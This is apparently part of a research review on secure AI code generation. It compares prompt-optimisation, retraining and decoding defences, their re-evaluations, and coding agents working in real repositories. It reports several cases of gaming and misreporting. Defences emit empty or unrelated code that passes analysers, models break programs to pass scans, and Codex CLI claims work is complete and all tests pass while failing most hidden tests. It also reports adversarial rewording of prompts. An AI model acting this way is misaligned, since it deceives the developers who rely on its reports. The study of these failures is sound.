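The studies compare PromSec with methods that change the model or how it generates code. SafeCoder retrains a model on 465 security examples covering 23 types of weakness, together with ordinary instructions and answers. HexaCoder also retrains the model, using synthetic examples produced with CodeQL's help. CodeGuard+ does not change the weights. It steers the model's choice of each token towards code that meets certain constraints, and adds advice to the prompt, such as the name of a C function that prevents a memory error. Someone must write the constraints for each task, so they need to know in advance which weakness to expect. The studies also include SVEN, which uses learned vectors.

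The scores reported in the original papers are hard to compare. *Position* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026), a short paper that reviews all five methods without rerunning them, points out that the original tests were incompatible. The PromSec paper counts findings from Bandit and SpotBugs, the SVEN and SafeCoder papers rely on CodeQL, and the CodeGuard+ paper combines CodeQL with another analyser on 91 prompts.

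The same group (Tessa and colleagues) ran its own experiment in January 2026, testing SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec. They left out HexaCoder and several other newer methods because these either lacked the material needed to reproduce them or differed little from older ones. Dai, Xu and Tao tested the same three methods and CodeGuard+ in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2026), the published version of their 2025 preprint. In October 2026, Kadam followed the literature review mentioned in the first section by rerunning 66 methods for improving generated code.

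| | Tessa and colleagues | Dai and colleagues | Kadam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | SVEN, SafeCoder, PromSec | The same three and CodeGuard+ | 66, of which 29 target security |
| Models | CodeGen, CodeLlama 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Several open models and GPT-4o | Gemma 4 31B |
| Security checks | CodeQL, Bandit, GPT-4o, tests | CodeQL, Bandit, Bearer, two language models | Security tests and a rule-based detector |

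### Can others obtain the same results?

The published results can mostly be reproduced. When Tessa and colleagues repeated the original test of SVEN, CodeQL passed 93.7% of the programs from the mid-sized CodeGen model, compared with the 92.3% that He and Vechev had reported.

Kadam checked many more methods. Before comparing them, Kadam tried to reproduce one published result for each under the original conditions. Of the 66 methods, 14 had no suitable number to check, and 48 of the other 52 came within 5% of the published result. This success rate may be slightly inflated, because Kadam could adjust an implementation up to twice and stopped as soon as the number was close enough.

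The 66 methods include GRASP, which arranges secure-coding rules in a graph and leads the model through the relevant ones as it revises its code. In INDICT, a related method, a safety critic and a helpfulness critic discuss the draft before the model revises it. Both methods work through prompts but don't search for better wording, so they are closer to RCI than to prompt optimisation.

The published numbers are therefore mostly sound as measurements. The other two questions cause more trouble.

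### The same programs under different measures

Tessa and colleagues scored each method's programs in several ways, using tasks from CodeSecEval, a set of Python tasks with tests that check both what a program does and whether it has the targeted vulnerability. The researchers expected 670 programs from each method, ten for each of 67 tasks, and counted missing programs as failures. The table gives results as shares of those 670.

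| | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model wrote a program | 79.4% | 73.4% | 100% |
| CodeQL found nothing | 66.3% | 64.8% | 98.5% |
| Bandit found nothing | 61.2% | 54.6% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4o judged it secure | 7.0% | 10.1% | 20.6% |
| The program ran | 33.4% | 36.4% | 40.0% |
| It passed the tests of function and security | 5.8% | 3.0% | 13.3% |

CodeQL finds no problems in 98% to 99% of PromSec's programs, and Bandit finds none in 81%. But only 13% of the programs run and pass the tests. Another 27% run but fail the tests, and 60% do not run properly.

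Tessa and colleagues divide the CodeQL figure by the test figure and conclude that static analysers overestimate security by 7 to 21 times. The ratio is 7.4 for PromSec, 11.4 for SVEN and 21.6 for SafeCoder. Much of the gap consists of programs that don't work, which CodeQL is not designed to detect. The programs that ran but failed include both vulnerable ones and ones that gave a wrong answer, so the ratio does not measure how many vulnerabilities CodeQL missed.

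According to the paper's summary, 37% to 60% of "secure" outputs did not work, but those percentages are shares of all expected programs, not of the ones that an analyser passed. The table allows a rough correction. For PromSec, 60% of programs were broken and CodeQL flagged only 1.5%, so at least 58.5% were broken programs that CodeQL passed. That is at least about 59% of the programs it passed. The same reasoning gives 50% to 69% for SVEN and 44% to 57% for SafeCoder.

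The researchers also report a "consensus" score for programs that pass all the analysers and the tests, which is 7.0% for SVEN, 10.2% for SafeCoder and 15.5% for PromSec. These figures cannot be right as defined, because they are higher than the share of programs that passed the tests. The test results alone are safer to use.

GPT-4o's totals were closest to the test results, but it judged individual programs poorly. It approved 10.1% of SafeCoder's programs when only 3.0% passed the tests, so at least 70% of the programs it approved failed.

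More seriously, the experiment did not run the models without the defences. CodeGen is a weak model that solves between 7% and 19% of standard programming exercises at the first attempt, depending on its size. SVEN's 5.8% may therefore be due more to CodeGen than to SVEN. PromSec used a stronger model, so its higher score doesn't show that prompt optimisation works better than learned vectors or retraining.

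### What the defences did to working code

Dai and colleagues compared each defence with the unmodified model on two collections of more than 1,000 tasks each. One collection, SecCodePLT, had no functional tests, so they had a language model write inputs for each task and ran the reference solution on those inputs to get the expected outputs. This produced an average of 7.5 tests per task.

The combined score gives partial credit, unlike the secure-and-functional rate. A program with a vulnerability scores zero. A secure program that passes most of its tests gets some credit, because a developer could finish it with little effort, but one that passes very few gets almost none.

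Many of the techniques more than halved the base model's performance when Dai and colleagues measured security and function together. The techniques often deleted the vulnerable lines or produced what the researchers call "garbage code", which was unrelated to the task. The group tested included retraining and decoding methods, so this result doesn't measure the effect of prompt optimisation alone.

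In one example, DeepSeek-Coder had to write a function that creates a number of text files in a given folder and writes a random digit in each. Without CodeGuard+, its code passed every test. With CodeGuard+, it wrote the imports, the function's first line and a return statement, but left out the rest.

The researchers say that the ordinary answer was vulnerable because it created a folder from outside input without checking the path. This is debatable, since the task was to write a function that uses whatever folder the caller chooses. If only trusted code calls the function, the warning is a false alarm. Even the combined score therefore depends on how an analyser defines security, although this does not justify the empty replacement.

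PromSec's failures look different. Tessa and colleagues describe a task that required a function called `create_private_key` to generate an encryption key. After PromSec's rewriting, the model produced code that generated a key securely, but as a script without the function. The tests failed because `create_private_key` did not exist. In another task, the function received a web request as an object with a form attached. PromSec's version treated the request as a dictionary and crashed.

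Both mistakes fit the weakness described earlier, that PromSec's description of the repaired code can leave out a function name or the type of an input. A "non-functional" program can still be useful, since a programmer could repair the first example in seconds, but the failures are too common to ignore. The PromSec team and their co-authors also reported that nearly all the programs had partly or fully changed in function, in their companion paper on SGCode, the website that runs PromSec.

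SVEN also scores much lower when security and correctness are measured together. Tessa and colleagues cite a result from the paper that introduced CodeGuard+, in which 71.9% of SVEN's programs counted as secure but only 29.1% were both secure and correct.

### When analysers disagree

Adding analysers changes the security score even if nobody tests whether the code works. Dai and colleagues found that CodeQL can miss more than 20% of the vulnerabilities in generated code. In one case, even with an extended set of rules for this type of weakness, CodeQL did not flag a program that ran a user-supplied shell script without checking it for malicious commands.

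Tessa and colleagues describe a program from SVEN that decodes a login token from a web request and loads it with `pickle`, a Python module that can run code hidden in the data it loads. An attacker who sends a crafted token can take control of the server. Bandit and GPT-4o flagged the program, but CodeQL found nothing. According to the researchers, CodeQL stopped tracking the data when it passed through an error-handling block.

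This matters for any method that uses a single analyser as its score. Kadam measured the effect with a loop that shows the model what three analysis tools, including Bandit, found in its code and asks for a revision. On Gemma 4 31B, the share of programs with at least one security finding fell from 44.8% to 15.4%. On CWEval, the benchmark from the POSec experiments, the secure-and-functional rate rose from 49.5% to 56.3%, which is within the margin of error of 7.4 points.

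Kadam compared the 29 security methods in the rerun with a simple procedure that generates several programs and keeps the best. A rule-based detector reported fewer findings for 23 of the 29 methods than for this procedure, but only six of the 29 had a higher secure-and-functional rate on CWEval.

### Changing the wording of the request

Users phrase the same request in many ways, and some text that a coding assistant reads may come from an attacker. Tessa and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the comments in each task without changing the tests. One version turned the instructions into informal questions a beginner might ask. Another reversed any security advice, so the comment discouraged the protection. Others removed most of the comments.

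They began with the inventors' own measures, under which the effects were moderate:

- CodeQL passed 93.7% of SVEN's programs with the original wording. The figure fell by about 13 percentage points when the advice was reversed and by 9 with informal questions.
- SafeCoder fell from 89.0% to 80.6% with reversed advice and to 86.3% with informal questions.
- PromSec's score did not fall at all. Bandit passed 88% of its programs originally and between 90% and 98% after various changes, including the addition of irrelevant code.

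Reversed advice is a harsh test because it partly measures obedience. A model that leaves out a protection because a comment discourages it is also following instructions. Informal questions are a fairer test of whether a defence depends on particular wording. Tessa and colleagues describe SafeCoder's drop of 2.7 points as "minor sensitivity rather than severe brittleness".

SVEN's second set of vectors is designed to make code less secure. With these vectors, reversing the advice raised the share of secure programs from 35.2% to 46.3%, while with the secure vectors it lowered the share. The rewording therefore seems to have weakened the influence of both sets, rather than simply persuading the model to write worse code.

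Tessa and colleagues repeated two of the rewordings on CodeSecEval and got much worse results. The next table again gives shares of all expected programs.

| | Original wording | Reversed advice | Informal question |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN: CodeQL found nothing | 66.3% | 61.0% | 49.6% |
| SVEN: passed the tests | 5.8% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| SafeCoder: CodeQL found nothing | 64.8% | 71.8% | 37.3% |
| SafeCoder: passed the tests | 3.0% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
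| PromSec: CodeQL found nothing | 98.5% | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| PromSec: passed the tests | 13.3% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

With PromSec, CodeQL's approval rose slightly, but the number of programs that passed the tests fell from about 89 to 21 with reversed advice and 32 with informal questions. The share that did not run rose from 60% to 71% and 76%, respectively. The researchers suggest that a confusing request triggers more rounds of repair. This would explain why approval rose while fewer programs passed the tests, because each round can remove a finding but can also lose part of the task. They did not repeat the PromSec runs to measure chance variation, but the fall in passing programs is large.

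SafeCoder's CodeQL figure dropped with informal questions mostly because the model often didn't write a program. It wrote one in only 45.7% of cases, down from 73.4%. CodeQL passed 82% of the programs the model did write, compared with 88% before.

These experiments do not show how well an optimised system prompt works when the user's request is reworded. PromSec builds its prompt from the individual request, so a change in the request affects everything that follows. A SecureForge prompt stays the same whatever the user writes, so rewording might affect its results less, but the user's request could also contradict it. A test would keep the system prompt fixed and vary only the requests, with a hand-written security prompt as a comparison.

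### Compared with generating several programs

Many defences call the model several times, and the extra calls alone would help. Kadam therefore compared them with best-of-n, which generates n programs and keeps one. Kadam's version discards programs that fail the examples in the task description, then chooses the one with the lowest weighted count of analyser findings. In the main comparison, it used about four calls per task.

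Of the 66 methods, 51 did better than a single ordinary request. But only one beat best-of-n by more than the margin of error on the main measure of its goal. That was CodeChain, which aims to make code more readable. With 66 comparisons, chance alone would produce about two such results. Another 22 methods did worse than best-of-n by more than the margin of error.

The next table separates prompting from retraining and decoding. Some of the methods aim for readable or fast code rather than security. The table counts the methods that improved every measure of their goal, even if the improvement was within the margin of error. For the last column, Kadam compared each family with best-of-n at a similar number of calls.

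| Family | Typical calls per task | Better than one ordinary request | Better than best-of-n at similar cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.9 | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Retraining | 1.0 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Decoding | 3.8 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Retrieval | 3.1 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Analyser or test feedback | 4.9 | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Self-criticism | 5.1 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Several cooperating agents | 8.0 | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

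Prompting did slightly better than the other families, but the numbers are too small to rank the families with confidence. SecureForge is one of only two recent prompting methods that optimise the prompt itself, and it did not clearly beat best-of-n. CodeChain was the only method that did.

This result is less damaging to SecureForge than it may sound, because a SecureForge prompt needs only one call per program once the search is over. Matching a procedure that needs four calls would be a good outcome. The comparison is also imprecise, since CWEval has only 119 tasks and the typical margin of error was about 6 percentage points, so it could easily miss a real gain of 4 points. All the results come from one mid-sized open model, whereas SecureForge's clearest gains in working, secure code were on stronger GPT models.

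The choice of methods also made disappointing results more likely. Kadam selected the recent methods partly because they had the largest reported gains over their own baselines. Some of those gains were probably due in part to luck or a weak baseline, and would be expected to shrink in a new test.

### Hand-written instructions in the same tests

In a separate experiment on four models, Kadam tested a plain instruction that named the desired quality, such as security. With a single call, the instruction raised Gemma 4 31B's secure-and-functional rate on CWEval by 11.4 percentage points. It lowered the rate by 1.0 to 8.8 points on Claude Opus 5.5, gpt-oss-120b and a smaller Gemma model. The margins of error were 5 to 9 points, so some of these falls may be noise, but the instruction did not help every model.

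Gemma 4 31B is also the model that Kadam used to compare the 66 methods. On it, the plain instruction reached about 61% with one call, while best-of-n reached 55% with four. The difference is within the margin of error, but it suggests that the instruction is a strong baseline for this model. Kadam's comparison did not include the instruction as a reference, so an optimiser could beat an ordinary request on Gemma 4 31B and still do no better than a sentence written by hand.

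Kadam tested Self-Refine, a general-purpose self-criticism method related to RCI. With four calls, it changed the secure-and-functional rate by between −3.2 and +2.2 percentage points across four models, and the rate was lower than with best-of-n on all of them. RCI might do better because it prompts the model specifically to look for security problems. Kadam found no earlier study that compared RCI with other methods using the same number of calls, although much of its reputation comes from comparisons with single-call prompts.

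The same research gives some reason to doubt that security methods always damage working code. On an older set of programming exercises, 58 of the 66 methods scored below an ordinary request, but on newer exercises, published after the model's training data ended, 44 of the methods scored above it. Kadam suspects that the model had seen the older exercises in training, so any change to its usual answer was likely to hurt. Alternatively, its score on them may already have been too high to improve much. Neither explanation accounts for PromSec's broken programs, which failed tests written for the tasks they were meant to perform.

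### Which optimisers still need an outside test

PromSec has received the most outside testing. Besides the two re-evaluations, Tony and colleagues compared it with their own evolved prompts, which gave them an interest in the result. SecureForge has had one outside test, on one model.

None of the three studies includes the genetic-algorithm prompts or POSec among its prompt optimisers. The strongest evidence for both still comes from their inventors. POSec most needs a test on new tasks, because its prompts may contain solutions to the tasks used to evaluate it. The genetic-algorithm prompts most need functional and security tests, since Tony and colleagues relied on two analysers and one person's reading of the code. These tests would take little effort, because the prompts are short texts that work with any model, and running one on CWEval takes one call for each of the 119 tasks.

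## Security instructions for agents and real repositories

Researchers have tested optimised prompts almost entirely on single functions or files that a model writes in one reply. Coding agents often work on existing projects over many steps, so a security instruction is only a small part of what the model reads. The experiments with agents have used hand-written instructions, which help in some settings but barely help in others.

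### Building a web backend

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) asked models to write complete web backends, the part of a web application that runs on the server and handles users' requests. This is a larger task than writing a single function, but still short of agent work, because the model starts with no existing code and answers in one reply. The 392 tasks cover 28 applications, such as a forum and a store for credit card numbers, each requested in 14 programming frameworks.

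The benchmark starts each finished program, checks that it answers ordinary requests correctly, and then attacks it. One application is a calculator that receives a sum as text. The easiest solution passes the text to `eval()`, so an attacker can send code instead of a sum. Other attacks try to read files outside the permitted folder or search the database afterwards for unencrypted passwords.

Vero and colleagues tested 11 models on writing backends. Without a security reminder, the best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, produced a working and secure backend on 35% of tasks. On average, attacks succeeded against about half of each model's working programs. The researchers also tried a general reminder to follow good security practice, and an "oracle" reminder that named every weakness they would test for. The models are now obsolete, but the comparison of prompts is still informative.

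The oracle reminder produced the most programs that were both working and secure on every model compared, but it generally reduced the total number that worked. Vero and colleagues call it unrealistic because a developer rarely knows all the dangers in advance. The general reminder helped the three reasoning models considerably and the others very little, and it helped much more with some applications than with others. For the forum, models that had mostly written insecure programs wrote almost only secure ones when reminded, so they were able to avoid the flaw but had not done so without a reminder.

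*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested the same reminder on current agents running Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3. The agents were given 96 backend tasks with BaxBench's general sentence added: "Make sure to follow best practices for security and avoid common vulnerabilities." When the agents worked in an otherwise empty project, the sentence substantially raised the share of backends that were both working and secure for all three models.

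### Adding features to existing projects

Most programmers work on existing software. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 tasks built from repaired vulnerabilities in open-source Python projects. For each task, the researchers went back to the version before the repair, removed the whole feature that contained the flaw, and had a model write a request for that feature without mentioning security. An agent then had to rebuild the feature. The projects average 236,000 lines of code, and the original developers' solutions average 175.

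One task, taken from the Python web framework Django, is to write the function that checks a password at login. When an account has no usable password, Django's secure version performs a dummy calculation so that the reply takes about as long as usual. An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet wrote a function that returned immediately in that case, so an attacker could time the replies to find out which usernames exist. The agent's function checks passwords correctly and looks safe unless the reader knows how the rest of the login process behaves.

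Zhao and colleagues compared three prompts with Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent, a program that lets a model work inside a repository. The baseline prompt already contained a general security reminder. In "self-selection", the agent first chose the likely weaknesses from a list and then wrote the code with them in mind. The oracle prompt named the weakness that the task tested for. The table shows the published percentages converted into numbers of tasks.

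| Instruction | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 106 of 186 | 22 of 186 | 21% |
| Self-selection | 93 of 186 | 27 of 186 | 29% |
| Oracle | 103 of 186 | 28 of 186 | 27% |

With the extra guidance, the agent produced only five or six more secure solutions. Endor Labs, a security company that runs its own version of the benchmark, treats differences of two to three percentage points as ordinary variation between runs. The gains were 2.7 and 3.3 points, so they could be mostly chance. Self-selection also lost 13 working solutions, which is harder to attribute to chance. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent concentrated on security and neglected other requirements.

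The agent was also poor at predicting its own mistakes. It listed about seven weaknesses per task, although a task usually tests only one, and still missed the right one at least a third of the time. Yet it did about as well with its own list as when it was given the correct weakness. Knowing the name of a weakness therefore seems to be a small part of the problem in a large project. The agent also has to work out where the weakness arises and how to prevent it without breaking anything.

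Wu and colleagues achieved large gains on three agents with one general sentence, but they started from a prompt that did not mention security, whereas Zhao and colleagues measured what more specific advice adds to a reminder. Both results can be true if the first reminder achieves most of what a prompt can. The models also differ by more than a year of development, and Wu and colleagues explicitly asked the agents to meet the functional requirements, which may have protected working code.

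Agents have improved greatly on SusVibes since then. In September 2026, Endor Labs reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Fable 5.1, produced working solutions for 87.2% of tasks and solutions that were both working and secure for 37.4%. Endor Labs uses a set of 200 tasks, so its scores are not directly comparable with those in the table.

Some scores in this kind of test are also too high. Compagna (2026), writing for Endor Labs, found that agents had recalled the projects' published repairs from training or discovered traces of them in the files they were given. In tests of security prompts, a reminder could therefore raise the score by leading the agent to recall the published repair instead of working out a safe design.

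### Copying flaws from nearby code

Both the instructions and the existing code in a project influence what an agent writes, and the two can conflict. Sun and colleagues measured the effect of existing code by giving agents identical tasks and changing only the security of similar code elsewhere in the project.

In the backend tasks, the neighbouring code consisted of unrelated applications. Insecure neighbours lowered the share of backends that both worked and were secure by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure neighbours raised it by 4.4. The effect was much larger in 20 tasks from real C and C++ projects, where the agent had to study the existing code to fill in a missing part. In one of these tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol copied a data-size check from a neighbouring file with similar logic, but left the check out when that file lacked it.

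Across all 20 C and C++ tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the vulnerability on 91% of attempts with secure examples and 42% with insecure ones. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which Sun and colleagues tested only on these tasks, were also affected. The average difference across five models was 35.4 points. These figures probably overstate how often the code was fully correct, since the only functional check was whether the project compiled. Sun and colleagues also chose tasks with very similar code elsewhere, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary work.

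Prompts changed how much the agents copied:

- An instruction to follow the project's structure and style made insecure neighbours more harmful. For GLM 5.3, the loss doubled from 4.5 to 9.0 points.
- A warning not to bring in bugs from existing code brought Claude Opus 5 back to its score without neighbours. It helped GLM 5.3 partly and made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol.
- The general security reminder reduced the harm from insecure examples but did not remove it.

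Agents given the warning also benefited less from secure neighbouring code than agents told to follow the project's style. The warning apparently made them rely less on all existing code, not just the insecure parts.

When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. A separate review step, as in RCI, might therefore catch many flaws that an instruction at the start does not prevent. But the experiment included only code known to be vulnerable, so it does not show how often such a review would raise false alarms.

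### Evidence from real coding sessions

Benchmarks use tasks chosen because a mistake is likely, whereas *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers ordinary work. It contains almost 18,000 sessions between programmers and coding agents from more than 700 public repositories. The researchers ran Semgrep on each project before and after each commit (a saved set of changes) and counted the findings that appeared or disappeared. The table gives findings per 1,000 added lines.

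| Who wrote the committed code | New findings | Findings removed |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer only | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Programmer and agent | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Agent (at least 99% of lines) | 0.47 | 0.08 |

Code written almost entirely by agents had 3.8 times as many new findings per line as code written by people. The people who wrote their own code also had an agent available, for example to explain code or find bugs.

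Einstein and colleagues counted findings in the 203 Python tasks they drew from this collection. The original work introduced at least one new finding in 22 tasks (11%) and removed at least one in 4. In total, it added 53 findings and removed 21. In 146 tasks, the changed files had no findings before or after.

These figures show that agents leave suspect code in real projects, but not that using an agent caused the higher rate. People may let agents write whole web applications, where Semgrep has many patterns to find, and write other kinds of code themselves. Programmers who delegate everything may also review less. Developers chose to share these sessions, and about 16% of them come from the repository of the company that makes the recording tool. The collection also misses sessions whose output the programmer abandoned entirely.

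Line counts may also distort the comparison. The overall rate was 0.13 new findings per 1,000 lines. If that is an average over all added lines, agent-written commits can account for at most about 6% of those lines, because a larger share would have raised the average above 0.13. Yet agents wrote nearly all the code in 41% of sessions, so the other commits must be far larger. They may include copied libraries or generated files in which Semgrep finds little, which would make the human rate look lower than it is for code people typed.

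Baumann and colleagues did not compare sessions with and without security instructions, and such a comparison could mislead. The rules could look effective because developers who write them may also review code more carefully. They could also look harmful, since developers may add them when their software handles payments or passwords. To isolate the effect, researchers have to give the same agent the same tasks with and without the instruction, as Wu and colleagues did.

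### Security rules in instruction files

Developers can give an agent standing instructions in a file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the agent loads at the start of each session. These files work like a system prompt for a single project, so they would be a natural place for an optimised security prompt, but few of them mention security. *Agent READMEs* (Li and Kashiwa, 2025) found security requirements in 14.8% of 2,303 such files and test procedures in 75.9%. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) publishes hand-written guidance for developers who want to add security requirements, but none of the experiments above tested it.

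An agent may not obey a written rule. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, checked whether a Claude Code setting could enforce each security rule in 481 public CLAUDE.md files. A setting can enforce "Do not run rails credentials" by blocking that exact command. But settings only match commands and file paths, so they cannot enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens", which requires detecting whether code contains a secret. Only about 4% to 16% of the rules had a matching setting, depending on how strictly Yan defined a match. A rule to use placeholders in SQL would also depend on the model following it, unless the developer added a scanner or another check.

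Rules can have side effects too. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested a 278-word rules file with four agents on small web projects. Each project had a three-step task and functional tests that the agents could not see. Dhuri found no real bugs of the targeted kinds with or without the file, so the experiment could not show whether the rules prevent them. But with the file, the share of hidden tests that OpenAI's agent Codex CLI passed fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 percentage points.

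Two of Dhuri's rules conflicted on these tasks. One required idempotency keys, labels that prevent a repeated request from, for example, charging a customer twice. The other required the agent to do exactly what the task specified, and the tasks did not mention such keys. Only Codex CLI added the keys as a requirement. Dhuri had given the task priority, so this failed the hidden tests. Another developer might have preferred Codex CLI's interpretation, but the case shows how a sensible general rule can break a particular program. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, Codex CLI also reported that the work was complete and all tests passed. The tests it had written did pass, but its code failed more than half of the hidden tests.

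An instruction file's effect on security is hard to measure in small experiments. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) had each agent attempt 36 tasks once per condition. Even deliberately bad guidance changed the share of secure solutions by only −8 to +6 percentage points, with no consistent direction.

### Would an optimised prompt help an agent?

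No published experiment appears to have tested an optimised security prompt in an agent that edits a repository over many steps. The SecureForge prompts improved results on tasks from SWE-chat, but only in single replies. Baumann and colleagues note that researchers have evaluated security prompts and security training mostly on artificial benchmarks. The closest work may be *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026), which develops reusable agent instructions from 164 SWE-chat sessions and tests them on 42 held-out ones, but it studies how agents work with individual developers, not secure code.

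A prompt optimised on single functions might do less for an agent, because the search can learn only from mistakes that its training tasks provoke. A self-contained file can reveal an unsafe SQL string, but not a login function whose timing clashes with code elsewhere. Missing access checks, which SecureForge did not reduce, are similar. A project's instruction file could state which users may see which records, but someone who knows the application would have to write it.

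The optimised prompt would also have to compete with insecure examples in the project, which the training tasks did not contain. Tian and Zhang's findings on attention suggest that the prompt's influence might also fade during a long session. Dhuri looked for such fading between the first and third steps of each task, but the result was inconclusive. The number of flagged spots per 100 added lines rose by 2.18, but the margin of error included zero and the flagged spots turned out to be false alarms.

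Unlike a model that gives a single reply, an agent can run a scanner itself. Shell commands make up more than 45% of agents' actions in SWE-chat. An instruction file could require a Semgrep scan before every commit, and an optimiser could search for wording that makes the agent handle the warnings sensibly. Any test of these instructions would need functional checks, because the models in Lunghi and colleagues' experiments often broke programs to pass a scan. A scanner would also miss the flaw in the Django function, because the function contains no suspicious pattern.

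Cost may be the main reason nobody has tried this. In SWE-chat, code written almost entirely by agents cost a median of $2.71 per 100 committed lines. At that rate, one attempt at an average SusVibes feature of 175 lines would cost nearly $5. A GEPA search with as many trials as the original GEPA experiments used per benchmark would cost roughly $9,000 to $33,000 for one model, far more than Tony and colleagues' search did. A smaller search or a cheaper model would cost less. A much cheaper first step would be to place an existing SecureForge prompt in an agent's instruction file and compare it with Wu and colleagues' single sentence on real repository tasks.
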